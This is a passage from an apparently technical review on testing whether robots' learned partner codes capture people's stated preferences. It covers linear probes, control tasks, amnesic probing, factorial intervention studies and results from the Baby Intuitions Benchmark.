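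Bellot and colleagues give the observer advantages a household robot would not have. They assume that the system acts optimally on its beliefs, that those beliefs are correct for the original patients, and that the observer can see the outcomes the system tries to improve. Even then, the observer can sometimes only narrow down what the system will do. Roughly, the observer can rule out more decisions when the new conditions were common in the original data. If the person at the cupboard had occasionally had help with the high shelf, a robot could infer more from the record about what they would do with its help.

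Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose two options really succeed 40% and 20% of the time, but the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. To them, the options seem to succeed 70% and 60% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeeded at those rates would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which person is which, however long they watch.

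They also show that an intervention can help reveal a different bias, which makes some people discount bad news more heavily the surer they already are. If an observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, while someone with this bias who is confident enough will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues have not settled whether passive observation could also reveal this bias.

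The same test cannot distinguish an unbiased person from someone who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because when every attempt fails, both see the same thing and respond in the same way. The change at the cupboard has a similar limit. It separates the person who likes the low mug from the other four, but not those four from each other, because it removes all their obstacles at once and each then takes the high mug 73% of the time.

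## Probing latent codes against stated preferences

A person's actions alone can't show whether they like the low mug, but a designer can ask them. If a probe can recover people's answers from codes that a robot computed from their actions, the codes contain something related to what those people say they want. It could be the preference itself, or a skill or habit that tends to go with it, and most of the effort in a good probing study goes into finding out which.

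### A protocol for the cupboard

A study of this kind could run as follows:

1. Record many people working with the robot on several tasks, such as fetching mugs and putting away plates.
2. Train the encoder to predict actions, then freeze it so that its weights no longer change. If it kept learning alongside the probe, people's answers could shape the code, and the probe would find only what the researchers had put there.
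3. In a separate session, ask people to rate the options or to choose between pairs of them. The questions should say who does the reaching, since that can change the answer.
4. Train a linear probe to predict some of these people's answers from their codes.
5. Test the probe on people and tasks that were in neither the probe's nor the encoder's training data.

Let yᵢ be person i's stated preference, for example their rating of the low mug minus their rating of the high one, and let zᵢ be the average of their codes. The probe predicts

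ŷᵢ = a + b · zᵢ,

where b contains one weight for each number in the code. Training chooses the a and b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖b‖².

The second term discourages large weights, which helps when there are few people to learn from. If people chose between the mugs instead of rating them, the probe can predict the probability that they say "low" as σ(a + b · zᵢ), where σ is the same logistic function as in the choice model.

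For ratings, the usual score is the share of the variation between people that the probe explains,

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where both sums run over the test data and ȳ is the average rating. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than giving everyone the average rating scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

The choice of test data determines what a good score means:

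| Test data | What could raise the score besides a preference |
|---|---|
| New visits by the same people | Any trait that identifies a person, because the probe can learn each person's rating |
| New people, same task | Any trait that goes with the preference in that task |
| New people, new task | Only traits that go with the preference in both tasks |

A study should also train a second probe on something much simpler than the code, such as the share of visits on which each person took the low mug. If this probe does just as well, the code may contain nothing about preferences beyond that share.

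*Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) reports probes for partners' behaviour in Overcooked, with separate results for familiar and held-out partners. Its proposed training method lowered the probe's error relative to a random baseline in all three training runs. But the average squared error for familiar partners was still 0.054, compared with 0.043 for always guessing the mean (an R² of about −0.25). The probes for held-out partners also did worse than a constant guess.

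### Reading a partner's speed from an agent's memory

The Overcooked study by Mon-Williams and colleagues follows much of this protocol, although it used only simulated partners and probed for their ability. The agent was a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. Its partners could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and they differed in how many time steps they had to wait between actions on each task. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing, so most test partners had combinations of speeds that the agent had never worked with.

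Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent, which could tell its partner which task to do at any moment, with two others. One had trained with only one partner. The other, a "non-influential" agent, had trained with the full range of partners but could not direct them. For the non-influential agent, the partner's task changed halfway through, which gave the agent a chance to observe both skills.

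They recorded each agent's memory while it played with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 random starting states, or seeds, for each combination. (An appendix describes testing with 24 partners.) They then trained linear probes to classify the partner's speed at one task from the average of the agent's memory between the start of the episode and a given time. The score accounted for how far off a wrong answer was.

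At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random numbers. As the agents gained experience of their partner, the probes improved for all three kinds of agent. They did best on the agent that could direct a wide range of partners. Surprisingly, the non-influential agent's memory revealed even less about its partners than the memory of the agent trained with only one partner, perhaps because the latter agent could still give orders.

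There is also some evidence that the first agent used this information. Its partners tended to spend more of their time on the task they were faster at, and this correlation was stronger than with the agent trained with one partner. But when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the first agent faster, it settled on a way of playing that ignored differences between partners, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

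In a second experiment, the partner changed in the middle of an episode. Half the training episodes included a switch at an unpredictable time. In the test, on three of the layouts, a partner that prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly was replaced after 300 of the 600 time steps by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. Points in a two-dimensional map of the agent's memory moved to roughly where they lay in episodes with the second kind of partner throughout. The memory therefore seems to reflect the current partner and not just the kitchen or the starting state.

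A third experiment used "blind" agents, which could perceive only their own square of the kitchen. They averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues infer that the blind agents also modelled their partners, but a teamwork score is less direct evidence of what a memory contains than a probe is.

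An important limitation of the main probing result is that the probe was trained and tested on the same partners, although those partners were new to the agent. Mon-Williams and colleagues split the data by seed, so 16 of each partner's 20 episodes went into the probe's training data and the other four into its test data. A linear probe that reads 128 numbers can, in general, assign any labels to 46 partners whose memories form separate clusters. The probe could therefore have learned which cluster belonged to which speed without finding any feature that would predict the speed of a 47th partner. The comparison between agents still has some value, because all the probes had the same opportunity to memorise.

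The same split could be badly misleading with people. If the code encodes the rhythm of each person's reach, a probe could learn to associate one person's rhythm with liking the low mug and another's with liking the high one. It would then score well on new visits by the same people, even if rhythm had nothing to do with preference.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They studied ELMo, a network that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to read off the word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and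 memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared a linear probe with a more flexible one, a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

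The flexible probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. A linear probe is therefore a sensible default for a partner code, although it can also memorise a great deal, since it reached 71.2% accuracy on random labels.

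A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers, almost as high as the 96.6% it reached on the second trained layer. But its selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained version, compared with 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words when the layers were untrained. A robot study could run an equivalent check by probing an encoder with random weights, because raw movements may already reveal a good deal about a person.

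Researchers could build a control task for the cupboard by shuffling the ratings among the participants, so that each person keeps the same wrong rating for all their visits. If a probe predicts the shuffled ratings on new visits nearly as well as the real ones, it is mostly recognising people. The control is of little use when all the test participants are new, because the probe cannot have memorised their ratings from the training data. It is most useful when a study tests the same people on a new task, or has too few participants to reserve many for testing.

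*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks can be too unlike the real task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its new probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this to the assumption that success on a control task is due entirely to the probe, when the representation may itself contain what the task needs. Similarly, a partner code that separates individuals very clearly would make the shuffled ratings easy to learn, however simple the probe.

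Researchers still treat the method as a baseline, for example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of AI systems. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs two random controls, one that randomises the labels and another that randomises the direction in which the probe reads the numbers, and finds that they differ more in the spread of their scores than in the average. In a small robot study with 20 or 30 participants, a single shuffle could score high or low by chance, so it is better to shuffle the ratings many times and count how often the shuffled ratings score as well as the real ones.

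### When skill stands in for preference

Testing on new people prevents memorisation, but it doesn't remove a trait that goes with a preference throughout the population. Suppose that people who find high shelves easy to reach also tend to like the mugs they keep there, and that skill S and stated preference W have a correlation of 0.6. On a scale where both have mean 0 and variance 1,

W = 0.6 S + 0.8 U,

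where U is everything about the preference that is unrelated to skill, also with variance 1. Now suppose the code contains skill and nothing else. The best prediction of W is then 0.6 S, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64, so the probe reaches

R² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

With 60 participants, a result like this would easily be statistically significant, and it would replicate with new participants. But the code contains no information about preferences beyond what can be predicted from skill.

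To correct for skill, the researchers measure it separately and first use it alone to predict the stated preference, which gives an R² of 0.36. They then add the code and take the increase in R² as its contribution. The increase would be zero if the code contained only information about skill, and R² would reach 1 if the code captured the preference perfectly.

This works only as well as the measure of skill. If half of the variation in skill scores is random error, the scores explain only 0.18 of the variation in preference. Adding the code then raises R² to 0.36, so the code appears to contribute the other 0.18 even though it still encodes only skill. Researchers should therefore measure skill carefully, for example by timing reaches to marked spots when people have no choice to make. They would also need to measure fatigue, attention and habit, since each could produce the same false result.

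Another approach is to recruit a sample in which skill and preference don't correlate. Half of the people who like the high mug would reach it easily and half would struggle, with the same split among those who like the low mug. A code that holds only skill would then score zero without any correction. Rabinowitz and colleagues achieved this balance in their gridworlds by swapping the objects each agent saw. With people, it may be hard to find enough participants for the rarer combinations, and the sample is balanced only for the traits the researchers measured.

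Researchers can also assign abilities to participants. Tisnikar and colleagues had 15 people each play 15 rounds of Overcooked with an artificial assistant. In each round, the rules barred the player from certain actions, such as handling vegetables or using plates. Every participant played under all three sets of restrictions, so a player's abilities in a given round did not depend on their personal traits.

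Even these known abilities were hard to infer from people's behaviour. Comparing each game with a single predicted plan got between 46% and 75% of the ten abilities wrong, depending on the restrictions. Comparing each game with a range of plausible plans reduced this to between 27% and 39%. Tisnikar and colleagues found that players with identical restrictions still chose different strategies, and they suggest modelling abilities and preferences together in future. Imposed restrictions are also simpler than real ones. A player who is not allowed to pick up a tomato feels no strain in reaching for it, so the design would not reproduce the trade-off between liking a mug and finding it tiring to fetch.

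### How far to trust the answers

A stated preference is itself an imperfect measurement. People misread questions, answer carelessly or feel differently from one day to the next. Suppose that each report is the sum of the true preference and a random error,

report = W + E,

and that W and E vary equally. The reliability of the reports, meaning the share of their variation that comes from true differences between people, is then

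var(W) / (var(W) + var(E)) = 0.5.

A code that contained the true preference exactly could predict W but not E, so its R² could not exceed 0.5. In general, random error multiplies R² by the reliability. The following table applies this to the skill example:

| What the code contains | R², perfect reports | R², reliability 0.5 | Added beyond skill, perfect reports | Added beyond skill, reliability 0.5 |
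|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill only | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| True preference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A raw score of 0.36 could therefore come from perfectly reliable reports and a code that contains no information about preferences beyond what skill predicts, or from unreliable reports and a code that captures 72% of the variation in people's actual preferences.

Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same questions twice, far enough apart that people don't just remember their first answers. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. Averaging several answers raises reliability. If each answer has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. But if someone's taste changed between the two sessions, the method wrongly counts the change as error.

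Asking more questions doesn't correct errors that all go in the same direction. Someone who has always taken the low mug may say they like it because they remember taking it. Their answer then depends on their past behaviour, which the latent code also describes, so a probe could score well even if neither the answer nor the code reflects what the person would enjoy most. Some drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator may have made a similar mistake, since they tended to prefer whichever style they believed was their own.

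Showing people the consequences of their answers may help. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), participants taught a robot their preferences in three tasks by choosing between pairs of options. They then watched the movement the robot had learned from their choices and judged whether it was what they had originally wanted. A probing study could do the same by having the robot fetch the mug that each person's answers indicate. If the result disappoints someone, the researchers have a reason to doubt that person's earlier answers.

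### Studies that compare codes with what people report

A limited search of preprints found no study that takes a code trained only to predict people's actions with a robot and tests it against those people's own stated preferences, though several studies come close. Other collections may contain such a study.

The most closely related study, *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023), is about driving and represents each driver by a code of three numbers. A network uses this code and the traffic to predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes. It also predicts the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The researchers trained the network on 30 people in a driving simulator and froze it, then fitted codes for 24 new drivers, who also filled in questionnaires.

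In the new drivers, the code's position along the network's "aggression" direction correlated at 0.92 with self-rated aggressiveness (R² of about 0.85). Training had deliberately built that questionnaire into the code, which makes the correlation less impressive. If the researchers fitted the new drivers' codes in the same way, each driver's own answers helped determine their code's position. The correlation with average speed, which comes from the driving itself, was 0.49.

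The questionnaire also asks how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Schrum and colleagues tested this by having each new driver ride in several versions of an automated car. One imitated the person's own driving, and two others shifted the code to make the car more aggressive or more cautious. More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version to the imitation, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one.

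Personality seemed to explain some of these differences. More conscientious people tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the imitation (a correlation of magnitude 0.71). The analysis was exploratory and covered many pairs of variables in only 24 people, so some of its correlations may be due to chance. If this one is real, part of what people want from a car depends on traits that a code of their driving may not contain. Basu and colleagues had already proposed that a system should learn how much each person's preferred driving style differs from their own, using other input as well as their driving. Researchers could use ratings like those Schrum and colleagues collected to test whether a driver's code predicts that difference.

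*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) also compared a model with people's reports of their immediate goals. Forty people worked with a simulated robot teammate on two tasks, moving boxes and rescuing flood victims. They clicked on the place they intended to go next and corrected their reports while watching a replay. The researchers trained a model of people's behaviour using 30% of these reports. When they gave the model an intention and let it act, it completed the matching step within 20 moves in 79% of simulations of the box task and 58% of simulations of the rescue task.

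These reports are probably more accurate than ratings of mugs, because people gave them during the task and could check them afterwards. But the interface let participants pick up a box only if they had selected it as their destination, which forced reports and actions to agree. Also, an intention to go to the nearest box is a short-term goal and doesn't show whether the person would rather have carried another one.

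*Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) directly compares a robot's predictions with stated preferences. In an online study, 60 people said how they would want a robot to serve each of five meals, including which dip it should offer and whether it should talk. The system's choices matched people's reported choices more closely as the meals went on, and from the second meal participants significantly preferred its suggestions to those of a version without personalisation. The study shows that collecting such preferences from dozens of people is practical, but it tests a system's choices about serving food rather than the contents of a code trained to predict a partner's movements.

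### What a high or low score leaves open

If a probe predicts new people's stated preferences well, even after researchers control for skill, fatigue, habit and attention, the code carries information about those preferences. This meets only the first of Harding's criteria for representation. The robot may not use that information. The policy in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, for instance, never receives the full code. Researchers can determine whether a robot uses the information only by changing the code.

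A low score is even harder to interpret. The reports may be unreliable, or the participants may have similar preferences, which leaves little variation for the probe to predict. The tasks may never have given people a reason to act on the preference. With only a few dozen participants, the probe may also miss a real relationship.

The code may also contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't recover. In He and colleagues' simulations, PALM's codes for the direction of the target formed a ring. Even if the ring were perfect, a linear probe predicting the direction as an angle would reach an R² of only about 0.61, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 at one point on the ring. A linear probe predicting the sine and cosine of the angle would reach 1. With people, researchers may not know what shape to look for. A more flexible probe might find it, but would also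 be better at memorising, so researchers would need to compare its score with its score on a control task.

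## Intervention studies that change the person, the situation or the code

Probing can't fully separate a preference from the traits that go with it, so researchers can also change one cause, keep the others as constant as possible and observe the effect. They might tire the person, move a shelf or edit the numbers in the latent code.

### What each change should do at the cupboard

The five people in the earlier example each take the low mug on 80% of visits, but for different reasons. Removing the obstacles one at a time, instead of all at once, can distinguish all five.

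Suppose that a stool removes the extra effort of the high shelf, whether that effort comes from low skill or from fatigue. Rest removes it only if the person is tired. Pointing out the high mug raises q, the chance of noticing it, to 1. A new layout puts both mugs in a different cupboard, at the same heights and just as easy to see, so the old habit no longer applies and h falls to 0. The choice model then gives these probabilities of taking the low mug:

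| Explanation | No change | Stool | Rest | High mug pointed out | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low skill | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fatigue | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Habit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

A researcher needs at most three of these changes to identify the reason. If the stool makes a difference, the researcher can remove it and see whether rest has the same effect. If the stool changes nothing, the researcher can point out the high mug and, if necessary, change the layout.

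Ten visits after each change would usually be enough. If the researcher treats six or more low mugs out of ten as "no change", the rule is wrong about 3% of the time, whether the person's true probability is 0.80 or 0.27. This assumes that one visit doesn't affect the next.

A person can also face more than one obstacle. Suppose someone likes the high mug better but notices it on only 27.4% of visits and finds it hard to reach. They take the low mug 95% of the time. Adding the stool alone lowers this to 80%, as does only pointing out the high mug, but doing both lowers it to 27%. A researcher who tried only one change at a time might conclude that the person mostly likes the low mug.

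Each prediction also assumes that the change affects only one thing. A stool in front of the cupboard may make people look up at the high shelf. Someone who had overlooked the high mug would then start taking it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the mug had been hard to reach. The researcher can check for this by leaving a stool that is too low to help and seeing whether people's choices change anyway. A new layout causes a similar problem, because people have to look around to find anything.

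### Making the low mug less attractive

Outcome devaluation leaves the obstacles in place and lowers the value of what the person usually gets. Suppose a chip in the rim lowers everyone's liking for the low mug by 3 points. The person who liked it better by 1.386 points now likes it less by 1.614, and takes it with probability σ(−1.614), or 0.17. The habitual person still takes it without thinking on 72.6% of visits. On the others they almost always choose the high mug, which they now prefer by 4 points, so their probability is

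0.726 + 0.274 · σ(−4) = 0.73.

| Explanation | Before the chip | After the chip | After the chip, high mug pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Low skill or fatigue | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Habit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A large drop shows that the person's choice depends on how much they like the low mug, but not that they liked it better than the high one. People who find the high shelf hard to reach respond the same way, because the chip makes the stretch worthwhile. Pointing out the high mug then distinguishes people who had overlooked it from people who take the low one out of habit.

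The test also assumes that people like the chipped mug less, an assumption that caused problems in studies of human habit. Researchers should therefore ask participants to rate the mug. They should also avoid damage that makes it harder to use, such as a loose handle, because that would change effort as well as liking.

Devaluation would be a hard test for a latent code. The habitual person's liking for the low mug falls by 3 points, but their behaviour barely changes, so the behaviour from which the code is computed contains little evidence of the change. If the code also barely changes, it may be tracking the person's behaviour correctly while missing a large change in what they want.

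### A factorial study of the code

Someone who wanted to know what moves a code could run a factorial study, which tests combinations of several changes. With two settings for each of five causes, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations:

- **Goal:** the researchers tell participants which mug they need, or pay a small bonus for it. A bonus is better if the other causes are to have any effect, because most people will follow a direct instruction whatever it costs them.
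- **Skill:** participants use their usual hand or their weaker one. If they work through a joystick, the researchers can make its response slower instead.
- **Fatigue:** participants start rested, or after holding a weight at shoulder height.
- **Attention:** participants do nothing else, or count backwards while they choose.
- **Habit:** participants are new to the cupboard, or have spent weeks taking the low mug from it.

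Because habits take a long time to form, half the participants would do the long practice and half would not. Each person could then do all 16 combinations of the other causes in random order, with enough time between sessions to recover from the exertion. Comparing all the sessions that include a cause with all those that don't gives the average effect of that cause. The design also shows whether causes depend on one another, as they do for the person who needs both the stool and the reminder.

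The researchers freeze the encoder and take the direction in which a probe reads stated preferences from the code. If b contains the probe's weights, this supposed preference direction is w = b / ‖b‖. For each cause k, they measure how far the average code moves along it:

d_k = w · (average code with the change − average code without it).

A useful measure is the ratio |d_k| / |d_goal|, which compares d_k with the movement that changing the goal produces. If the direction represents what people want, changing the goal should move the code a long way along it, and using the weaker hand should hardly move the code along it. The weaker hand may well move the code in other directions, because it changes how people reach. In the earlier example where skill alone let a probe explain 36% of the variation in stated preferences, the code would move along this direction when people used the weaker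 hand but not when the goal changed.

Researchers should also match the changes by the size of their effect on behaviour. Imagine a code that records only the share of visits on which someone takes the low mug. If a bonus and a stool each lowered this share from 80% to 27%, they would move the code equally far, so the ratio would be 1. If the bonus had a stronger effect on behaviour than the stool, the code would seem to distinguish wants from effort, even though it records only which mug people take. A code can pass the test with matched changes only if it also uses other evidence, such as how quickly people reach or whether they hesitate.

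Each change in the study depends on an assumption that could turn out to be false:

| Change | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or bonus | People come to want the mug | They follow the rules of the study without liking the mug, so the code may respond to instructions but not to tastes |
| Weaker hand or slow joystick | Only effort and errors increase | People watch their hand and overlook things on the shelves |
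| Prior exertion | Reaching takes more effort | People also want something different once they are tired |
| Counting backwards | People notice fewer options | They rely more on habit, or choose more randomly |
| Long practice | Repetition builds a habit | Practice also improves skill, and the habit may never form |

Tiredness could be especially misleading. Suppose the high mug is the larger one, and a rested participant who can reach it easily takes the low mug 27% of the time. Exertion adds 2.386 points of effort to the high reach, which alone would raise that share to 80%. But it also makes the participant thirsty, so they like the large mug 2.386 points more. The two effects cancel out, and the participant's choices don't change. If the code doesn't change either, the researchers may conclude that fatigue doesn't affect it, when they have changed two things at once. They can check by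 asking, before and after the exertion, which mug the participant would like the robot to fetch. Since the participant doesn't have to reach, a different answer suggests that their preference has changed.

### Swapping the objects

Interventions on simulated agents avoid most of these problems, because the programmer decides exactly what changes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses them to test whether networks that predict behaviour have learned what an agent wants. It adapts an experiment in which infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left again and took the bear, which suggests that they expected it to reach for the ball.

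In the benchmark's version, the agent is a simple shape that moves around a gridworld with two objects. Eight videos show it going to the same object in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. A model that has learned which object the agent prefers should predict a new path to that object, while a model that has learned only where the agent goes should predict the old path, which now leads to the other object. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the old path than for the new one, and guessing would score 50%.

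Gandhi and colleagues based their models on the ToMnet, though one model predicted the next frame of video instead of the agent's next action. The models had learned their training tasks well, including one in which an agent consistently chose the same one of two nearby objects, whose positions varied. But they scored only 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6% in the swap test. The model that scored 26.3% had encoded the place instead of the object. In about 70% of trials, the other two predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had done before.

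This is a warning about partner codes, because all three models would have seemed successful if the researchers had tested them only on episodes like those in training. However, the two models near 50% may have failed for a fairly ordinary reason. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the test episodes had longer paths, which may have caused errors in the part of the network that computes the embedding.

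The object and the place go together in all eight videos, so the videos alone don't show which one the agent wants. Even the correct answer therefore relies on a normative assumption, although the training episodes support it. Infants seem to share the assumption. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) measured how long 11-month-olds looked at the benchmark's videos. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the new object, both in a first experiment with 24 sessions (p = 0.040) and in a preregistered repeat with 48 (p = 0.049), though the effects were modest. They showed no clear difference on two other tasks, one with a new agent and one with the agent's usual object walled off, so the "correct" answers on those tasks may not reflect what infants expect.

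Later models have done better, though no learned model in the table below does well on every task. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) uses a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a video to relate to one another. *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) gives its network, IRENE, a graph of the objects in each frame and their relative positions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses a hand-written model of the agent, with one variable for its preferences and another for how efficiently it moves.

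| Model | Objects swapped | New agent appears | Usual object walled off | Agent was inefficient before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, simple network | 26.3% | 48.7% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Gandhi and colleagues, recurrent network | 48.3% | 48.2% | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| Gandhi and colleagues, video network | 47.6% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 50.1% |
| Hein and Diepold | 80.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 34.1% |
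| Bortoletto and colleagues | 48.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 96.6% |

The video transformer's score on the swap test is weaker evidence of a learned preference than it appears. Hein and Diepold found that the model did almost as well with one video as with eight, and that it relied mostly on the agent's first or last step. This works in the benchmark because each agent always chooses the same object. The person at the cupboard is less consistent, so a robot that saw only one visit would infer the wrong usual mug one time in five. The model also confused agents. When a new agent appeared, the model's predicted images showed the old one 27.9% of the time, which would be a serious fault in a robot that serves a whole household.

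IRENE has the opposite pattern. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can connect preferences to particular agents, which is surprising because it performs at chance in the swap test. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the objects stay in roughly the same places before the swap but move around in the new-agent task. IRENE may be able to learn a preference only from examples in which the agent follows an object from place to place.

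The test with the walled-off object is the closest to the high-shelf case. A model passes if it scores an agent's switch to the other object as more surprising when the usual object is still accessible. The learned models all score well above chance, but Gandhi and colleagues found that their video model often predicted that the agent would go to the object behind the walls.

The hand-written model does best by far, partly because its designers built in the assumptions that agents choose among objects, that they skip objects they can't reach, and that inefficient movement is separate from preference. It also receives the positions of everything directly, without having to interpret images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its measure of surprise on synthetic data, which Bortoletto and colleagues describe as similar to the test episodes. Its near-perfect scores show that these assumptions fit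 the benchmark's agents. They wouldn't fit as well for a person who can reach a high shelf but finds it tiring, because the model treats each object as either accessible or not.

### Erasing and swapping parts of a code

To find out whether the robot uses the part of the code that moves, researchers have to edit the code itself.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to do this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions that the probe used. For one direction w of length 1, the edited code is

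z′ = z − (w · z)w.

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. After that, they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because removing any directions may make BERT's predictions worse, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted, no change | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random directions removed |
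|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase quite accurately, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT's predictions suffered when the property was removed. Six properties are weak evidence of a general pattern, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful probe doesn't prove the model uses the information.

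Removing the supposed preference direction from a partner code could have a large effect simply because the code is short. PALM's code has four numbers, so removing any direction, even a random one, removes a quarter of its dimensions. This problem is less serious in BERT, but Elazar and colleagues met a version of it when they removed information about grammatical relations between words. They had to remove 738 directions, after which BERT predicted only 7.1% of words correctly. Removing 738 random directions also lowered its accuracy, to 12.3%.

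The other difficulty is that removing a preference can also remove part of whatever correlates with it. Suppose a code has two numbers, skill S and a separate influence U, and preference is W = 0.6 S + 0.8 U, as in the probing example. Removing the direction for W leaves 0.8 S − 0.6 U. A probe for skill then explains 64% of the variation in skill, down from 100%. If the robot does worse after the edit, the loss of information about skill may be the cause.

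Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of damage by giving the network the correct value of the removed property in a separate form and retraining its final stage. If performance recovers, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage. Prediction recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that edit had removed other useful information too. Researchers could do the same with a robot by telling it each person's favourite mug. But the retrained robot might learn to use a fact it had ignored before, so recovery doesn't prove that the original robot used it.

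Swapping may be a better test than erasing when a code is short. The researchers take two people, A and B, and give A's code B's position along the preference direction:

z_new = z_A + (w · z_B − w · z_A)w.

Suppose A likes the low mug and B likes the high one. If the robot uses the direction as a preference, swapping only that direction between their codes should make it bring A the high mug, but still approach from the same side and at the same speed. Swapping the whole code would show much less. When Rabinowitz and colleagues shuffled their embeddings, predictions got worse, which showed that the network used the embeddings but not which part it used or why.

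Even a partial swap can produce a code that no real person would have, such as one that combines a frail person's slow reach with a strong liking for things on high shelves. The robot may then behave oddly because it has never encountered such a partner. Choosing pairs who are similar in everything the researchers have measured except their preferences helps avoid this. If the swap does switch the mugs, it shows only that the number affects which mug the robot brings. The swap might have the same effect if the number recorded who can reach the high shelf instead of which mug they prefer, so the researchers still need the factorial study to find out what changes the number.

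### Robots that expose a partner's goal

A robot can also run small interventions of its own while it works. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that steers its partner towards "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of policies that someone with that goal might follow. It scores a situation s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

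M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(a | s), πⱼ(a | s)),

where πᵢ is the average policy for goal i, and D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that balances progress on the task against what it expects to learn. After the person acts, it updates its belief about their goal with Bayes' rule.

In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. If the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which both recipes need. The person then has to fetch something more specific, such as sugar for a parfait or salt for oatmeal, and the robot can infer the recipe from that choice. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), an earlier paper on collaborators whose goals can change, explains why this works. Nobody can repeat an action, so when the robot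 takes the actions that suit many goals, it leaves the person with those that suit only a few.

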